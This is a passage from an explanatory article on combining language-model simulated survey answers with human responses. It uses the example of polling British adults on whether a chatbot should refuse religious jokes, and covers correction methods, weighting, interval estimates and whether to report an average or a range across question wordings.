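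A company can't save money by measuring the model's error under one wording and using it to correct the estimate under the other. In the joke example, the model overestimates the share of people who would choose refusal by 19 points under one wording and underestimates it by 4 under the other. Subtracting 19 points from the model's 44% under the second wording gives 25%, when the true figure is 48%. The correction therefore increases the error from 4 points to 23, which is the size of the excess sensitivity. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* uses similar arithmetic, called anchoring, to apply a correction for a whole population to its subgroups. Anchoring works well there because a model tends to make similar errors for both.

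The parts of the sample can differ in size. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) studies how to divide interviews among questions before anyone has answered them. A company could treat each wording as a separate question and assign more people to the wordings where it expects the model's errors to vary most.

### How much the model adds

*Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, 2026), presented at the conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), compares prompting, fine-tuning (training a model further, here on survey answers) and correction. It tests four language models on one question about food intake and two Pew questions, about living standards and the Supreme Court. Each correction used 100 human answers. The table shows the average error as a percentage of the true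 mean.

| Source of the simulated answers | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on earlier answers from the same survey | 34.7% | 2.8% |
| Fine-tuning on other survey data | 86.2% | 3.5% |
| Prompting with demographic details | 55.6% | 4.3% |
| Prompting with personas drawn from past answers | 50.8% | 5.4% |

Krsteski and colleagues multiplied the model's answers by a weight between 0 and 1, chosen to make the corrected figures as precise as possible. The average weight was 0.3 for the question about living standards, 0.15 for food intake and only 0.05 for the Supreme Court, so the model's answers had little effect on the corrected figures. At best, combining 100 human answers with the model's answers was as precise as using 114 human answers alone. The average gain ranged from under 2% to 7%, depending on the method. With a weight of 1, the same combination was only as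 precise as 57 to 68 human answers alone.

The researchers also tested how to divide 1,000 human answers between fine-tuning and correction. The error was smallest when 20% went to fine-tuning and 80% to correction. In the food survey, an overall correction reduced the error in six of seven subgroups but raised it from 4.6% to 7.3% for women. They kept the prompts fixed throughout, so these results don't show how wording affects the error.

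Wei and Zhu found similarly small gains on a much larger set of questions. They corrected predictions for 37 opinions in the General Social Survey and 46 health measures, using census data on more than three million people. The best language models added the equivalent of 2.8% more interviews for the average opinion and 2.6% for the average health measure. Conventional statistical models trained on earlier years of the same surveys added 7.5% for opinions and 12.2% for health measures.

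Language models have an advantage on new questions, because there are no earlier answers on which to train a conventional model. For people's ratings of their own health, GPT-5-mini predicted answers about as well as a conventional model trained on 1,000 people. Most questions about chatbots are new, so a language model may be the only predictor available. However, opinions are generally harder to predict from demographic facts than health is.

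*What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* tested sixteen models on 961 older questions and on 250 poll questions asked after the models' training. Depending on the model, an estimate was on average as accurate as the answers of 6 to 23 randomly chosen people on the older questions and 7 to 49 on the new ones. Combining all sixteen models raised the best figure on the older questions only from 23 to 25, because the models share most of their errors.

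Putting real answers to other questions in the prompt improved the estimates more than adding other models did. On weekly American polls, the estimates of the strongest model, Claude Fable 5.2, were as accurate as a survey of 31 people. Adding twelve other models raised that number by 1.5, while including the real results of three other questions from the same survey raised it by about 7. With half the survey's results in the prompt, the estimates were as accurate as a survey of about 50 people.

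The paper also gives a rule for pooling a model's estimate with survey interviews. If the model is worth r people, its estimate gets the weight of r extra respondents, and pooling it with n interviews is on average as accurate as n + r interviews. Unlike the prediction-powered correction, this rule doesn't remove the model's bias on a given question. For example, if 62 of 100 people favour refusal and a model worth 23 people gives 81%, the pooled figure is 65.6%, which is further from what people think. The rule improves accuracy on average over many questions, but half of the best model's total squared error came from its worst tenth of questions. The paper also scores models against polls with the same wording, so being worth 23 people means being as accurate as 23 people who were all asked the same, possibly slanted, question.

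### When nobody has answered the question

If there are no human answers to a new question, a researcher can look at how wrong the model was on earlier questions. In *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability*, Tan and Zrnic (2026) subtract the model's figure from the human figure on each past question, find a range that contains most of the differences, and add each end of that range to the new simulated figure. If nearly all past differences were between −25 and +5 points, a simulated 81% would become a range of 56 to 86%.

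One test of this method used 33 average "feeling thermometer" scores from the 2020 American National Election Studies, such as how warmly Independents felt towards Muslims. GPT-3.5 produced the simulated answers, and the 2016 survey supplied the past gaps between simulated and human answers. Ordinary confidence intervals, which treat simulated answers as real ones, contained the human average in only one of the 33 cases (3%). The adjusted intervals contained it in 97% of cases, but they were typically 30 points wide on a 100-point scale.

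In a second test, GPT-4o simulated approval of American presidents in four regions at 12 dates. The ordinary intervals failed in all 48 cases, while the adjusted ones succeeded in all of them. For supporters of the president's party, the adjusted intervals were 44 points wide on average, too wide for most decisions.

The guarantee requires the new question to be like the old ones, as if all were drawn at random from one pool. An agenda-setter who searches for the wording with the highest simulated result breaks this condition, because the search favours wordings on which the model overestimates. The adjusted range is also designed to cover people's answers to the same wording, which may differ from the target. In the invented example, the range of 56 to 86% includes the 62% that people would give but just misses the target of 55%.

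### Checks for consumer panels

Companies that buy simulated consumers need to know whether correction is possible at all. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (Tigre and Souto, 2026) proposes three checks for deciding whether to trust the simulated consumers, correct them or walk away.

| Check | Good sign | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap between simulated and real customers | After weighting, the panel keeps over 10% of its effective size | It keeps under 1% |
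| Calibration of simulated answers against real ones | A slope of 0.5 to 1.5 in every subgroup | The slope changes sign between subgroups |
| Stability across models | Models rank subgroups alike (correlation above 0.8) | The correlation is below 0.5 |

The slope is the change in real answers that goes with a one-point change in simulated answers. The thresholds are working defaults, and the paper is inconsistent about slopes outside 0.5 to 1.5. It recommends abandoning the simulation in one passage and using caution in another.

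A panel can pass the third check and still give badly wrong estimates. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Falcon-40B all ranked Democrats, Independents and Republicans correctly by their warmth towards the Democratic Party. But real Democrats gave the party 73 points out of 100, while the models estimated 90, 84 and 55 respectively. Tigre and Souto therefore require some human answers before anyone trusts a panel. They also warn that when models disagree about the ranking, averaging their answers hides the disagreement.

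The paper's own correction needs a complete list of everyone the company invited, including those who didn't reply. In tests that hid some real answers from two datasets, the bias was tiny when the chance of a reply depended only on recorded characteristics. But when that chance depended on the answer itself, the corrected thermometer scores were 5 to 6 points off, and the 95% confidence intervals almost never contained the true value.

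Each check applies to only one family of questions, one model version and one prompt. The same simulated consumers passed the checks on grocery purchases but did poorly on tests of reasoning errors such as anchoring. A company that rewords its question should therefore repeat the calibration check with people who have read the new wording.

### One figure or a range

Suppose the company has corrected results for several fair wordings. It could publish their average or show how far they differ.

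One argument for reporting a single figure is that it helps the company decide whether its chatbot writes the jokes, and makes it easier to compare Britain with France or this year with last, which the company may want to do. If people have a settled view that each wording distorts a little, the average across wordings is also the best estimate of that view. A range lets each side of the debate quote the end it likes, and it tends to widen as the company tries more wordings. If results vary between wordings with a standard deviation of 6 points, the expected gap between the lowest and highest results is 14 points with 5 wordings and 22 with 20, even though public opinion is the same.

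A weakness of averaging is that the result depends on how many versions of each kind are in the set. With one wording that gives 62% and one that gives 48%, the average is 55%, but with three that give 62% and one that gives 48%, it is 58.5%. The company should therefore choose the wordings and their weights before it sees any answers.

The case for reporting a range rather than an average is that instability is itself a finding about public values. If 62% favour refusal under one wording and 48% under the other, at least 14% of adults would answer the two questions differently. Reporting only the average, 55%, would hide this difference. And if people form their preferences when asked, there may be no settled view for the average to estimate.

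Showing the spread of defensible results has a precedent in many-analyst studies, where several teams analyse the same data and readers see how much their conclusions differ. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) extends the approach to AI agents, which also reach different but defensible conclusions.

Reporting a range is justified only if the range comes from people's answers. The uncorrected simulation runs from 44 to 81%, but most of that spread comes from the model's excess sensitivity rather than from the public. Small human samples can also exaggerate the spread. If ten wordings go to 100 people each, the highest and lowest results will differ by about 15 points by chance alone, even if the wording has no effect. The company should subtract this sampling variance before calling the public unstable.

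### The same result published both ways

Suppose 500 randomly chosen adults answer each wording about religious jokes, and the company uses their answers to correct its simulation. With a single figure, its announcement could read:

> 55% of British adults want our chatbot to refuse jokes about religion. This is the average over two wordings that we chose in advance. The margin of error is 3 points.

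With a range, it could read:

> Between 48% and 62% of British adults want our chatbot to refuse jokes about religion, depending on how we word the question. Support is 62% when we ask about jokes that "mock a religion" and 48% when we mention the freedom to joke. The margin of error is 4 percentage points for each figure.

Both announcements are accurate, but they could lead to different decisions. Readers of the first would conclude that a majority wants the chatbot to refuse, since even the bottom of the margin is 52%, while readers of the second would see that the majority disappears under a wording that both sides accept as fair. For this result, the company should report the range before the average. If the two wordings had given 58% and 64%, it could report the 61% average first with little risk of misleading readers, because both results would support the same decision.

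Either announcement should link to the unadjusted percentages from human respondents for each wording. Wei and Zhu suggest that analysts report survey-only and model-assisted estimates together. Readers could then check how much the model changed the result. The change should be very small if 500 people answered each question.
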